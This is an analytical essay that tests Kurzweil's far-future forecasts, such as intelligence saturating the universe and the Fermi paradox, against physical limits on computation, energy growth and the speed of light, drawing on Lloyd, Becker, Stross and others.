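In his 2002 talk *The Intelligent Universe*, Kurzweil extended the growth of computing three centuries ahead to predict what will become of the universe. He was speaking at a meeting of scientists organised by the website Edge, where cosmologists had already discussed how the universe began and how it might end. Kurzweil complained that such discussions always leave out intelligence. He gave asteroids as a small-scale example. Large ones have struck the Earth every few tens of millions of years, but he expects that none will again, because engineers will see the next one coming and destroy it without breaking any law of physics. He thinks a far more intelligent civilization could control events on a cosmic scale in the same way, by cleverly exploiting the laws of nature.

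### Filling the universe in 300 years

Computing grows when engineers make components smaller and when factories make more of them. Kurzweil expects further shrinking to become difficult at scales smaller than atoms. He calculates that at some point in the 22nd century, civilization will be using nearly all the available matter and energy in the solar system, and will then have to spread to other stars.

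To estimate how long the rest of the universe would take, he assumed that computing capacity grows at least a thousandfold every decade. Three centuries contain thirty decades, so capacity would grow by a factor of

(10³)³⁰ = 10⁹⁰

The physicist Seth Lloyd, who spoke at the same meeting, had estimated that the universe could hold about 10⁹⁰ bits of information. Kurzweil concluded that intelligence would saturate the universe within 300 years if the speed of light is not a limit. He stressed that this condition was a conjecture. *Intelligence could saturate the universe, says Kurzweil* (2002), a notice on his website KurzweilAI, repeated the condition. If light speed is a limit, he said, the expansion will still begin within 200 years but will be slow. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil wrote that the expansion would then take billions of years and would never extend beyond the part of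 the universe that light can reach.

Kurzweil's calculation compares a growth factor of 10⁹⁰ with Lloyd's 10⁹⁰ bits. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd put the memory of all the world's computers in 2001 at about 10²¹ bits, which he considered an overestimate. That memory needs to grow by a factor of only 10⁶⁹ to reach 10⁹⁰ bits, which takes 230 years at Kurzweil's rate. After 300 years it would reach 10¹¹¹ bits, far more than the universe can hold by Lloyd's estimate. Kurzweil's mistake therefore made his forecast more cautious than his assumptions required.

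*The Singularity Is Near* contains a related error. Kurzweil gives the capacity of the universe as 10⁹⁰ calculations *per second*, and the upper limit for the solar system as 10⁸⁰. The universe would then have only ten billion times the capacity of the solar system, although our galaxy alone has more than ten billion stars. His own limit for a kilogram of matter, 10⁵⁰ calculations per second, implies about 10¹⁰³ for the universe, and Lloyd's figures imply about 10¹⁰².

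The table shows when Kurzweil's double exponential formula would reach these levels if the world spent a trillion dollars a year on computing.

| Level | Calculations per second | Year on Kurzweil's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit for the solar system | 10⁸⁰ | 2114 |
| Kurzweil's figure for the universe | 10⁹⁰ | 2123 |
| Corrected figure for the universe | 10¹⁰³ | 2134 |

Correcting the error delays the date by only eleven years. But on this curve, civilization would go from using one solar system to using the entire universe in twenty years. In that time, a civilization expanding at the speed of light could reach only the nearest hundred or so stars. Nearly everything in the fast forecast therefore depends on the conjecture about light.

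If nothing can travel faster than light, the volume a civilization can reach grows with the cube of time. That volume would grow eightfold between the hundredth and two-hundredth years of expansion, whereas a thousandfold increase every decade would give a factor of 10³⁰ over the same period. Kurzweil accepts that exponential growth "will hit a wall during the twenty-second century", because civilization will either have filled the universe or be unable to spread fast enough. Any forecast for later centuries must therefore rely on something other than the law of accelerating returns.

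### The assumptions behind each forecast

Kurzweil's far-future predictions depend on several assumptions, and some of the predictions need many more of them than others do.

| Prediction | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Computing approaches the limits of the solar system in the 22nd century | Exponential growth continues for another century, using methods that nobody has yet built |
| The resulting civilization solves problems that defeat people today | More computing provides general problem-solving power |
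| Intelligence spreads through the reachable universe over billions of years | Self-copying interstellar probes are possible, and a civilization builds them and keeps sending them |
| Intelligence fills the whole universe within 300 years | All of the above, and there is a way round the speed of light that civilization finds and puts to use in time |

The slow expansion is the most modest of the predictions about other stars. Kurzweil imagines swarms of many trillions of nanobots travelling at close to the speed of light. A few would settle in another planetary system, copy themselves from local materials, and receive further instructions transmitted from home. If a civilization took ten thousand years to develop such probes, the delay would matter little to an expansion lasting billions of years, so someone who rejects both the law of accelerating returns and the 2045 date could still believe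 this forecast.

Both versions also require a civilization that wants to expand. In the 2002 talk, Kurzweil said that wanting ever-greater horizons is in "the nature of intelligence and evolution". He also said that our very intelligent successors will be able to decide whether to continue expanding. If so, they may stop, and we cannot predict their choice from any estimate of their computing power.

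Kurzweil often moves from calculations per second to intelligence without comment, so it is easy to miss his assumption that computing provides general problem-solving power. Suppose someone wants to break a code by trying every possible key. Each extra binary digit doubles the number of keys, so a computer 10⁹⁰ times more powerful could handle keys only 299 digits longer. Kurzweil would reply that a superintelligence would look for a better method, and he has good evidence that better methods have produced enormous gains in the past. But some problems may not have a much better method, and we cannot identify them from the amount of computing available.

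### From "possible" to "will happen"

In the same talk, Kurzweil said that if there are ways around the speed of light, "they'll be found". He had made the same argument in 2001 about any limit that physicists currently recognise. It reflects a conviction he states in *The Power of Ideas* (2005), the prologue to *The Singularity Is Near*. He writes that whatever difficulty people face, "there is an idea that can enable us to prevail", and we can find it.

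The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed a more careful version of this view. EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* defines it as the hypothesis that people will eventually obtain every technological capability that the laws of physics allow, as long as research and development continue. Bostrom's conjecture sets no deadline, whereas Kurzweil sets a date and assumes that exponential growth will supply enough intelligence to meet it.

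Bostrom's conjecture, even if we grant it, covers only what will happen if there is a way round the speed of light. For the 300-year forecast, Kurzweil also has to assume that a way exists. His evidence consists of theoretical work on wormholes, which are shortcuts through space, and some disputed measurements suggesting that the speed of light has changed very slightly over two billion years. He argues that engineers specialise in amplifying subtle effects. When he described these ideas to Tipler, a physicist who himself expects intelligent machines to take over the universe, Tipler replied that they contradict the laws of physics as we now understand them.

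Even if Tipler is wrong and no known law forbids such a shortcut, a law that physicists haven't discovered yet may forbid it. In 1900 they knew of no law against travelling faster than light, and Einstein supplied one five years later. A civilization with far more intelligence would be better at either finding a way around the limit or proving that there isn't one.

Kurzweil acknowledges that circumventing light speed is speculative, and says that his forecasts for the 21st century do not rely on it. But he writes that if he had to bet, he would bet that it is possible and that we will do it "within the next couple of hundred years". A bet is a reasonable way to express a hunch, and it becomes misleading only when someone repeats the 300-year figure without the condition that light speed can be circumvented.

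In the *Epilogue*, Kurzweil first suggests that our descendants could create and colonise other universes "if there is a way to do this". Within two pages, he concludes unconditionally that the accelerating pace of evolution "will continue until the entire universe is at our fingertips".

He uses a similar argument for the power of individual computers. He estimates that a kilogram of matter could perform 10⁴² calculations per second, and admits that the engineering is daunting. But he argues that a civilization with computers that powerful would probably work out how to reach 10⁴³, then 10⁴⁴, and so on, and that "we can make the same argument at each step". The argument cannot hold at every step, because Kurzweil himself puts the limit at about 10⁵⁰, and a civilization's earlier successes would not help it go beyond that.

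Uncertainty also builds along such a chain. If each of the eight steps from 10⁴² to 10⁵⁰ has a 90% chance of success given that the one before succeeded, the chance of completing all eight is 43%. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity Is Near* calls detailed storytelling one of the book's two persistent problems. Detail makes a forecast easier to imagine, but each claim that has to be true makes the forecast less likely.

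### Why nobody else is visible

Kurzweil also uses the law of accelerating returns to explain why astronomers have found no other civilizations. He once shared the usual view behind SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, that technological civilizations must be common because there are so many planets. In *What Have You Changed Your Mind About?* (2008), he cites the astronomer Frank Drake's estimate of 10,000 such civilizations in our galaxy and Carl Sagan's estimate of about a million.

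If there were many other civilizations, they would have started at very different times, and most of those ahead of us would be ahead by millions of years. Kurzweil thinks a civilization needs only about 250 years to get from sending messages on horseback to filling its solar system with intelligence, so the older ones should have transformed their surroundings long ago. SETI researchers often compare their work to looking for a needle in a haystack, but he says each advanced civilization would produce "trillions of trillions of needles". Since we see no sign of them, he concludes that we are probably the first.

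Some people suggest that other civilizations destroyed themselves or chose to stay hidden. Kurzweil accepts that either could be true of any one civilization but finds it incredible that one or the other is true of billions. This is a good reply only if civilizations make these choices independently, because their number doesn't matter if something in the nature of technology leads them all the same way. Kurzweil mentions one such explanation, the futurist John Smart's suggestion that advanced civilizations consistently leave for new universes they have created. He can hardly rule out such uniformity in principle, because his own argument assumes that all civilizations develop along the same exponential path.

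The absence of any sign of alien civilizations shows at most that two claims are not both true: that many older civilizations exist, and that such civilizations quickly become visible. Kurzweil keeps the claim about visibility and rejects the one about numbers, but the absence is evidence against both. If someone initially gives each claim an independent 50% chance, the four combinations of true and false are equally likely. The absence rules out the combination in which both are true, and each claim is true in only one of the remaining three, so confidence in each falls from 50% to 33%.

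Someone who starts out 95% sure that civilizations quickly become visible will still be about 90% sure after seeing no sign of any, but will now give only a 5% chance that many exist. This is roughly Kurzweil's position, because he was already confident in the law of accelerating returns and the lack of visible civilizations slightly weakens the case for it.

The lack of evidence of other civilizations counts more heavily against Kurzweil's conjecture that the speed of light can be circumvented. If light speed is a limit, we should see only civilizations whose signals have had time to reach us. If a civilization can get around the limit within a few centuries of inventing computers, any older one, anywhere in the universe, should have reached us by now. So if the conjecture is right, none of the "billions of trillions of planets" Kurzweil spoke of can have produced such a civilization before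 ours.

Kurzweil admits that this would make our position extraordinarily unlikely, but compares it to the apparent good fortune of living in a universe whose laws allow life. By the anthropic principle, we could only find ourselves in such a universe, because nobody would exist in any other kind to notice it. But members of the tenth civilization to evolve could also discuss their place in the universe, unless an earlier civilization had prevented them from evolving, for instance by filling the universe first. The comparison therefore works only if Kurzweil's forecast of rapid expansion is correct.

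The searches provide limited evidence. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil reported that astronomers had checked all star systems within ten million light years for signals of at least 10²⁵ watts, roughly what a civilization using the full power of a star might send. Project Phoenix, a far more sensitive search, had covered only 500 of the half trillion star systems he gives for our galaxy. Since he expects civilizations to reach the power of a star within a century or two of inventing radio, the less sensitive search is the relevant one for his argument. The lack of signals is much weaker evidence against civilizations that use radio as we do and never become more powerful.

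### Exponential progress without the cosmic purpose

Kurzweil sees the spread of intelligence as the purpose of the universe as well as its future. In the interview *The technology of universal intelligence* (2003), he said that filling our part of the universe with intelligence could be called "an end in itself". Fisher and Severini argue that later writers about AI dropped this cosmic purpose but kept the accompanying belief in continuing exponential progress.

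Some writers call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists". Strong transformationalists believe the transformation is inevitable, while weak ones believe it is only likely. These writers count Vinge as a strong transformationalist because he wrote in 1983 that the Singularity was certain, even though nobody could yet predict which technical process would cause it. They also put Kurzweil in this group, and say he defends inevitability by attributing a purpose to the history of the universe.

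Kurzweil anticipated this reading. In 2001 he wrote that words such as "destiny" were "observations about the end result, not the basis for these predictions". He based the predictions on economic competition, citing his own speech-recognition company as an example. Customers would pay perhaps a quarter of the current price for the previous version of its software, and the company couldn't give away the version before that. Firms that failed to keep improving went out of business. If this is his real argument, later writers could drop the cosmic purpose without losing anything they needed. However, competition for customers explains why companies improve their products each year much better than it explains why a civilization would fill distant galaxies with computers.

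Fisher and Severini use Bostrom as their main example of the weak version. They say he makes the transformation conditional on current technological trends continuing indefinitely and on superintelligence being feasible. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and used surveys of experts to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. Fisher and Severini reply that the experts had probably absorbed the same ideas, so relying on surveys only hides their influence. They note that 31% of those invited to the more recent survey responded, and that about 68% of the respondents came from conferences run by the people who made the surveys.

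These figures are a good reason to suspect a biased sample, but they don't show that the respondents extrapolated an exponential curve. Bostrom's own writing also fits that description poorly. His technological completion conjecture requires research to continue, but the pace could be slow and steady. According to *Nick Bostrom*, an introduction to his work, he considers four futures for humanity in *The Future of Humanity*: extinction, repeated collapse, a plateau, and a "posthuman" condition. Since he takes a plateau seriously, he is not assuming endless exponential growth. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* likewise summarises his 2014 book as a warning about what true AI might do "if it is realized". Bostrom does clearly share Kurzweil's belief that people will eventually build whatever physics allows.

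Sam Altman fits the strong version better. In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, he wrote that technological progress follows an exponential curve and that the coming changes are unstoppable. He also wrote that the future can be almost unimaginably great if people plan for these changes. Fisher and Severini merge these last two claims and omit the condition when they describe him as predicting a future "as 'unimaginably great' as it is 'unstoppable'".

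Fisher and Severini's criticism is harder to apply to Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI. They say that in *The Coming Wave* (2023) he avoids giving the cosmos a purpose only by treating technology as a force with its own fate. But they acknowledge that he also explains progress by demand, falling costs, and companies' incentives. These explanations may stop holding if demand falls or governments change the incentives. Suleyman also devotes much of the book to how governments and companies might contain powerful technologies, which would make little sense if he thought nobody could influence their course.

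Fisher and Severini's most important practical claim is that believing an outcome is inevitable helps bring it about. Companies and governments convinced that someone will build human-level AI have a strong reason to build it first, so they invest more and progress speeds up. Fisher and Severini credit Vinge with noticing this pressure in 1993. They argue for the effect without measuring it, but the history of computer chips shows that it is plausible. Moore's law held for decades because the industry kept increasing its research effort, and it had more reason to do so if it expected the trend to continue.

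The same belief can also make people do less. Kurzweil reports that the philosopher Max More worries that people who expect a Singularity to solve every problem may stop working on today's. Kurzweil shares More's dislike of this "passive Singularitarianism", partly because he thinks even small delays in new technologies cause deaths. Whether the belief makes people do more or less, it can change only what depends on human effort. It may bring human-level AI sooner, but it has no effect on whether there is a way around the speed of light.

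## Does the argument ignore the laws of physics?

The magic wand objection is that forecasters invoke a future superintelligence to dismiss obstacles without showing how anyone would overcome them. The science fiction writer Charles Stross used the image in *The High Frontier, Redux* in June 2007, though he was writing about space travel. He asked what kind of story about colonising other stars a reader could still believe, and concluded that the travellers would need "outrageous amounts of cheap energy", highly efficient robot probes, or a magic wand.

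Stross imagined sending one astronaut in a two-tonne capsule to Proxima Centauri, the nearest star, in 42 years. The capsule has to travel at a tenth of the speed of light, or 3 × 10⁷ metres per second, so its kinetic energy is

½ × 2,000 × (3 × 10⁷)² = 9 × 10¹⁷ joules

Slowing down at the destination doubles the energy required to about 2 × 10¹⁸ joules, as much as the world's power stations produced in five days. Even this figure assumes a perfectly efficient engine and life support that never fails, and Stross admitted that such equipment was close to a magic wand.

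Stross's essay doesn't mention Kurzweil, and it deliberately leaves out mind transfer and advanced AI, on which Kurzweil relies. People also made the phrase stronger as it spread. In *The Impossibility of Colonizing the Galaxy*, a post on the technology site Slashdot, OriginalArlen told readers that Stross had shown colonisation to be impossible, although Stross had written that interstellar travel was not impossible, "quite the contrary".

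Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in cosmology, makes a similar charge against Silicon Valley's futurists, including Kurzweil, in *More Everything Forever* (2025), the book that contains *Machines of Loving Grace*. He uses the image of a genie instead of a wand. Science News' *Tech billionaires’ vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed — and dangerous* quotes him as saying that "there's no genie inside a computer that will grant us three wishes".

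The objection combines two complaints. One is that the forecasts break the laws of physics. The other is that, even if physically possible, they assume away practical obstacles, such as the difficulty of building life support that lasts for decades. The first is more damaging if true, because no later invention could make the forecasts possible. net.wars' *More Everything Forever*, a review of Becker's book by the journalist Wendy Grossman, recalls the advice she got when she asked how to tell the impossible from the merely distant: "If it violates physics, you can ignore it." To apply that rule to Kurzweil, we need to know the physical limits and how close his forecasts come to them.

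### How much one kilogram can compute

Seth Lloyd, the physicist whose estimate for the universe Kurzweil used, calculated the limit on speed in 2000. When a bit changes from 0 to 1, some physical system moves from one state to another that can be told apart from it. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for this, and the time is shorter if the system has more energy. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, concluded that a computer with energy *E* can perform at most

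2E/πħ operations per second

where ħ, the reduced Planck constant, is about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. By Einstein's E = mc², one kilogram contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so it can perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Engineers can't get round this by using many processors at once. If they divide the energy among a thousand processors, each one runs a thousand times more slowly.

Lloyd doubted that anyone would build such a machine. The one-kilogram computer would have to turn all its matter into energy, and its memory would look like "a thermonuclear explosion". Removing its errors alone would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun gives off.

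He also calculated a lower figure for ordinary matter. A kilogram holds about 10²⁵ bits if each atomic nucleus stores one, and each bit can change about 10¹⁵ times a second, which gives 10⁴⁰ operations per second. Kurzweil's figure for a cold one-kilogram computer is 10⁴², because he assumes about a hundred bits per atom.

For comparison, an Nvidia H100 card, which AI companies bought in large numbers in 2023, weighs a little over a kilogram and performs about 10¹⁵ calculations per second.

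| One-kilogram computer | Operations per second | Years to get there from the H100, doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matter, by Lloyd's estimate | 10⁴⁰ | 166 |
| Ordinary matter, by Kurzweil's estimate | 10⁴² | 179 |
| Lloyd's absolute maximum | 5 × 10⁵⁰ | 237 |

The real times are perhaps twenty years shorter, because each of the card's calculations takes roughly a thousand simpler operations. Either way, these limits would stop the trend long after 2045 but within a few centuries.

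The limits may also be lower. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* accounts for gravity's effect on clocks and finds bounds a thousand times tighter than Lloyd's for parallel computers and a billion times tighter for serial ones. For ordinary matter, the bound falls only from 10⁴⁰ to 10³⁹.

Becker points to a much closer limit, the size of the atom. *Machines of Loving Grace* notes that a silicon atom is about 0.2 nanometres across and that the smallest transistors so far are about 0.3 nanometres. Nobody can build a transistor from less than one atom, so he concludes that the exponential shrinking of silicon transistors is over. He is right about the transistors, but they make up very little of a computer. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and something like 10²⁵ atoms, which is more than 10¹⁴ atoms per transistor. Physics leaves a lot of room for computers that use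 the other atoms, provided their designers can deal with the heat.

### Heat and reversible computing

John von Neumann speculated in the 1950s that every logical operation must give off a minimum amount of heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that this is true only of operations that destroy information. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so anyone who sees the output can work out the input. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. If its output is 0, the inputs could have been 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0, and the gate has lost the record of which. At the level of atoms, however, physical processes never lose information, so the missing record must end up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. For each bit erased at temperature *T*, the heat is at least

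kT ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree. At room temperature this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An H100 uses about 5 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each calculation, over a hundred million times more, so engineers still have plenty of scope to improve ordinary chips.

Landauer's limit does not apply to reversible operations, which keep enough information to run backwards, and in 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can perform any computation using only these. One reversible gate has three inputs. It passes the first two through unchanged and flips the third only if both of the others are 1, so it can act as an AND gate without losing information. As Lloyd explains, a reversible computer can take energy from a battery, use it to perform an operation, and return it afterwards. Engineers have built reversible circuits that waste much less energy than conventional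 ones. But real computers make mistakes, and removing each bit of error still dissipates kT ln 2 of energy.

Kurzweil relies on reversible computing in his answer to what he calls "the criticism from Malthus", that exponential growth must run out of resources. The answer comes from *The Singularity Is Near*, and Alan's *Responses to contrarianism in AI*, a page on the website LifeArchitect, reprints it. Kurzweil agrees that there are limits but writes that "they're not very limiting". He argues that computers with reversible gates need energy only to send out their results and correct their errors. He also expected the world to use 30 trillion watts in 2030 and calculated that solar panels could provide all of it from 0.03% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

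Kurzweil's own figures for 2045 show how much his forecast depends on reversible gates. He dates the Singularity to the time when the computers produced in one year can together perform 10³⁵ calculations per second. At Lloyd's rate for ordinary matter, ten milligrams would be enough, so the amount of matter is not an obstacle. The table shows how much power these computers would need. For comparison, the world now uses about 20 terawatts (20 trillion watts) for all purposes, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight.

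| Type of computer | Power for 10³⁵ calculations per second |
|---|---|
| As efficient as an H100 | 50 billion terawatts |
| At Landauer's limit, erasing 1,000 bits per calculation | 290,000 terawatts |
| At Landauer's limit, erasing 1 bit per calculation | 290 terawatts |
| Reversible, with one bit of error per million calculations | 0.0003 terawatts |

The second row shows the least power that a conventional design could use if each calculation were an ordinary multiplication, and it is more than twice the power of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. Chilling the computers wouldn't help, because the refrigerators would use at least as much energy as the chilling saved. The last row shows only about 290 megawatts, as much as a large data centre uses.

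Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 therefore breaks no law of physics, but at the size he gives, it needs a type of computer that is still experimental. A smaller Singularity could run on conventional computers. At Landauer's limit, they would need the same 290 megawatts to match all living human brains, whose combined capacity he puts at 10²⁶ calculations per second. Human-level AI, which he forecasts for 2029, would need even less. Objections to either forecast have to rest on something other than fundamental physics.

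The energy limit is much more severe for Kurzweil's next stage, in which computers use most of the matter in the solar system. He estimates that they could perform at least 10⁷⁰ calculations per second. At 3 degrees above absolute zero, roughly the temperature of empty space, the Sun's whole output would be enough to erase about 10⁴⁹ bits per second. No more than one calculation in 10²¹ could then erase a bit or make an error that needed correcting. Such reliability is physically possible, but a limit that requires it is more severe than "not very limiting" suggests.

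### Becker's energy argument

Becker attacks the idea of indefinite growth. In Justin Hendrix's interview *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense* (2025), Becker says that if energy use kept growing by 3% a year, people would be using all the energy on Earth in a couple of hundred years, all the Sun's output a thousand years after that, and all the energy in the observable universe a few thousand years later.

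He was speaking from memory, but it is easy to do the sum. Starting from 20 terawatts, the number of years needed to reach a power *P* is

ln(P / 20 terawatts) / ln(1.03)

| Energy source | Power in watts | Years at 3% growth | Years at 1% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight absorbed by the Earth | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 290 | 870 |
| Total output of the Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 1,030 | 3,070 |
| All the stars in our galaxy | about 10³⁷ | 1,850 | 5,480 |

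Becker's figures are roughly right, although the Sun's output would be enough for only about 740 years beyond the first limit, not a thousand. If people produced the first amount of energy by nuclear fusion on the ground instead of collecting it from sunlight, the extra heat would warm the planet by nearly 50 degrees Celsius.

Space enthusiasts often reply that the resources beyond the Earth are practically endless. *Extrapolating to Infinity (and Beyond)*, a physicist's review of Becker's book, answers that the parts of space we can reach are finite, and so is the energy in them. Even a civilization that finds ten times as much energy can keep growing at 3% a year for only 78 more years. *exponentials vs the universe*, an essay that sets out to make the best case for techno-optimists, concedes that raising the limit does little to prolong exponential growth.

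Becker says that many of the people he criticises miss this point, but Kurzweil doesn't. He accepts that growth has limits, and that intelligence will spread only slowly beyond the solar system if the speed of light is a fundamental barrier. He conjectures that growth could continue for 300 years, until intelligence fills the universe, but only if there is a way round that barrier. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who is much less hopeful than Kurzweil, defends him on this in *The Singularity Is Far*. Aaronson writes that Kurzweil knows every exponential eventually levels off, and expects current trends to continue only until they meet fundamental physical limits.

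The argument also has little bearing on 2045. Nineteen years of growth at 3% would raise the world's energy use from 20 terawatts to 35, and sunlight could supply thousands of times that much. Computing can grow much faster than energy use as long as chips keep becoming more efficient. Becker's calculation applies to computing only once chips can't become any more efficient, and reversible computers could delay that for a long time.

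His historical examples raise a different problem for Kurzweil, because those trends stopped well short of any physical limit. In 1960, researchers at the University of Illinois found that the human population had been growing faster than exponentially for two thousand years. They calculated, as a joke, that it would become infinite on 13 November 2026. On that day, the population was about 8.3 billion. Growth had been slowing since the 1960s, mainly because families chose to have fewer children.

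The top speed of human travel is an even clearer case. It rose exponentially through trains, cars, aeroplanes and rockets until May 1969, when the crew of Apollo 10 returned from the Moon at 39,938 kilometres per hour. No one has travelled faster since. That speed is only 0.004% of the speed of light, so Einstein's limit did not stop the growth. Someone in 1969 could have correctly said that the physical limits on speed were not very limiting. Kurzweil's reply about the limits of computing shows that growth can continue, but he needs his argument about successive paradigms to show that it will.

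### Why the speed of light matters most

Once a civilization has reached the physical limits on computing per kilogram of matter and has used all the matter nearby, it can add computing power only as fast as it can reach more matter.

Suppose it sends machines outwards in every direction at the speed of light. After *t* years they have filled a sphere with a radius of *t* light years and a volume of

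(4/3)πt³ cubic light years

After t years, this volume grows by a fraction 3/t each year, which is 3% after 100 years, 1% after 300 years and 0.3% after 1,000 years. An exponential keeps the same percentage growth for ever, so even a slow one must eventually outgrow the sphere. Over long distances, the cube overstates how fast the sphere takes in new stars, because our galaxy is a thin disc and the sphere eventually becomes wider than the disc is thick.

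The next table compares supply and demand for a civilization that has just used up the resources of its own star. It assumes that there are 0.004 stars per cubic light year, as there are near the Sun, and that each is as useful as the Sun.

| Years of expansion | Stars within reach | Stars needed for 3% growth a year | Stars needed to double every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 130 | 2 | 1,000 |
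| 100 | 17,000 | 19 | 10¹⁵ |
| 300 | 450,000 | 7,100 | 10⁴⁵ |
| 500 | 2.1 million | 2.6 million | 10⁷⁵ |

With growth of 3% a year, the civilization runs short after about 490 years. If its computing doubles every two years, as transistor counts did under Moore's law, expansion falls behind from the start, because the nearest star is more than four light years away and the civilization already needs four stars by the time the first machines arrive.

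In *The future of growth*, Vinding applies the same correction to energy. If energy use grew 2.3% a year, it would require the output of every star in the galaxy within 2,500 years. But the galaxy is 100,000 light years wide, so he calculates that growth must stop more than 500 years earlier.

Kurzweil thinks intelligence might fill the universe within 300 years if the speed of light is not a limit. If it is a limit, a civilization could spread no further than 300 light years in that time, and a sphere of that radius contains less than one part in 10²⁴ of the volume of the observable universe. The civilization would also be hard to think of as one mind, because a message would take 600 years to cross the sphere and its two sides would have to do nearly all their thinking separately. Kurzweil said in 2002 that the whole universe would be able to arrange everything "according to its will",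 but an intelligence whose parts take centuries to communicate would be closer to having many separate wills.

The expansion of the universe sets a final limit. Galaxies more than about 14 billion light years away recede faster than light, so nothing we send can ever reach them. Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), asked how much computing any civilization could do before everything else was out of reach. They imagined self-copying machines that travel outwards at nearly the speed of light, turn the matter they find into radiation, and beam it home.

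Only machines that stop within half the distance to the horizon can send anything back, so the civilization can draw energy from only an eighth of the volume within it. The expansion of space also stretches the returning light, so on average only an eighth of its energy arrives. The civilization therefore collects 1/64 of the energy within the horizon. Krauss and Starkman calculated that this is enough to process 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits, and concluded that Moore's law can't continue for more than 600 years in any civilization.

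They assumed that processing each bit uses energy, which reversible computers might avoid. But they also considered machines that compute on the spot and send home only the answers. These machines are limited by how fast matter can compute and how much time is left before they lose contact, and together they process about a sixth as many bits.

A simple calculation supports the figure of 600 years. Starting from a single bit, it takes 399 doublings to reach 1.35 × 10¹²⁰, which at one doubling every eighteen months is 598 years. If the world's computers already process around 10³⁰ bits a year, they have used up about a hundred of those doublings, and only about 450 years remain. In practice, the exponential growth would end much sooner, long before the universe ran out of energy, because energy can't arrive faster than light. Half the distance to the horizon is seven billion light years, so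 the civilization would have to wait billions of years for the energy meant to sustain a few centuries of growth.

### Overruling natural laws without repealing them

Kurzweil anticipated the charge that he ignores physics. In his 2002 talk, he said that intelligence can overrule physical forces, "not by literally repealing the natural laws", but by manipulating them with great subtlety. He later titled a section of *The Singularity Is Near* "Why Intelligence Is More Powerful than Physics".

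This is a good answer for many natural forces. Gravity pulls an aeroplane down throughout its flight, but the plane stays up because its wings push air downwards. Kurzweil gives the example of an asteroid that future engineers will destroy before it hits the Earth. Someone who considered gravity but not engineers would wrongly predict a collision, even though the engineers would break no law of physics in preventing it.

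Other laws rule out certain results whatever the method, so no second force can counteract them. Conservation of energy, for example, means that no machine can give out more energy than it takes in. Landauer's limit and the speed of light are laws of this kind. Engineers can bring a machine closer to such a limit, or find a way to do the job without crossing it. Reversible computing, for example, avoids the energy use that Landauer's limit requires by not erasing anything. Kurzweil also said that intelligence could manipulate the laws "to create any outcome the intelligence of this civilization decides on", but that is true only of outcomes that the laws permit.

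Kurzweil might answer that our present laws could be wrong. His chapter of replies to critics opens with Arthur C. Clarke's remark that a scientist who calls something impossible "is very probably wrong". But the famous mistakes of this sort were mostly about engineering, such as the claim that heavy flying machines would never work, even though birds could fly. The light-speed limit has survived more than a century of increasingly precise tests. Physicists may still revise the theory behind it, but Kurzweil can't count on a revision in his favour.

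Kurzweil also set a stricter standard himself in his 2006 reply to Kelly, where he wrote that anyone who extends an exponential trend must make sure that the paradigms to support it "are available and will not saturate". For computing up to 2045, he can name candidates, such as three-dimensional circuits and reversible gates. Filling the universe in 300 years would require a way to outrun light, and no such paradigm is available, so by his own rule the trend can't be extended that far. He openly calls this part of the forecast a conjecture, but it is false unless known physics changes.

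The slow version of Kurzweil's cosmic forecast, in which intelligence spreads for billions of years at less than the speed of light, is much easier to reconcile with physics. Stross's energy estimate was so large because it was for sending a person. A swarm of tiny probes weighing one gram in total would need only 4.5 × 10¹¹ joules to reach a tenth of the speed of light, about as much electricity as a dozen American homes use in a year.

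Even large starships would not violate the laws of physics. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Conundrum* (2007), a reply to Stross by the science writer Paul Gilster, describes two ways to travel between stars using known physics. The physicist Greg Matloff had calculated that a ship pushed by sunlight on a very thin sail could reach the nearest star in about a thousand years. Another physicist, Robert Forward, had designed a much faster laser-driven ship that could take a crew to a star ten light years away and back within a lifetime. Forward's design needs a lens hundreds of kilometres across in the outer solar system, and Gilster was willing to allow a thousand or even ten thousand years to build the equipment.

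Stross replied in the comments that he wasn't "a total head-in-the-sand skeptic" and had put an interstellar mission in one of his own novels. He objected to such missions mostly because nobody knew how to build the equipment. A swarm of cheap probes would have to slow down at its destination, find raw materials, and build a working factory from them without help. He had already listed self-copying robotic factories in his essay among the things that were "close enough to magic wands as it is".

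## Can enough intelligence overcome practical obstacles?

Many of the machines in Kurzweil's forecasts break no law of physics, but nobody knows how to build them. The magic wand objection applies here too, because he leaves that work to more intelligent successors. The economist John Quiggin raised this objection early, in his review of *The Singularity Is Near*, which he first posted as *Singularity draft review* (2005) under the name John Q.

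### Slow technologies that will no longer matter

Quiggin began by noting that the book had taken six weeks to reach him from the United States, as long as his great-grandfather would have waited for one to arrive by steamship, although by 2005 anyone with an internet connection could download shelves of books in minutes. He wrote that computing and communication had changed very quickly, while progress almost everywhere else had become very slow. The average American spent more time in the car than a generation earlier, and often travelled more slowly.

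Quiggin says that believers in the Singularity ignore or dismiss such facts. In their view, slow cars won't matter once people can upload their minds into computers and travel as signals at the speed of light, and slow deliveries won't matter once people can assemble whatever they want from raw atoms. He adds that Kurzweil assumes AI "will smooth out any rough spots" in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics.

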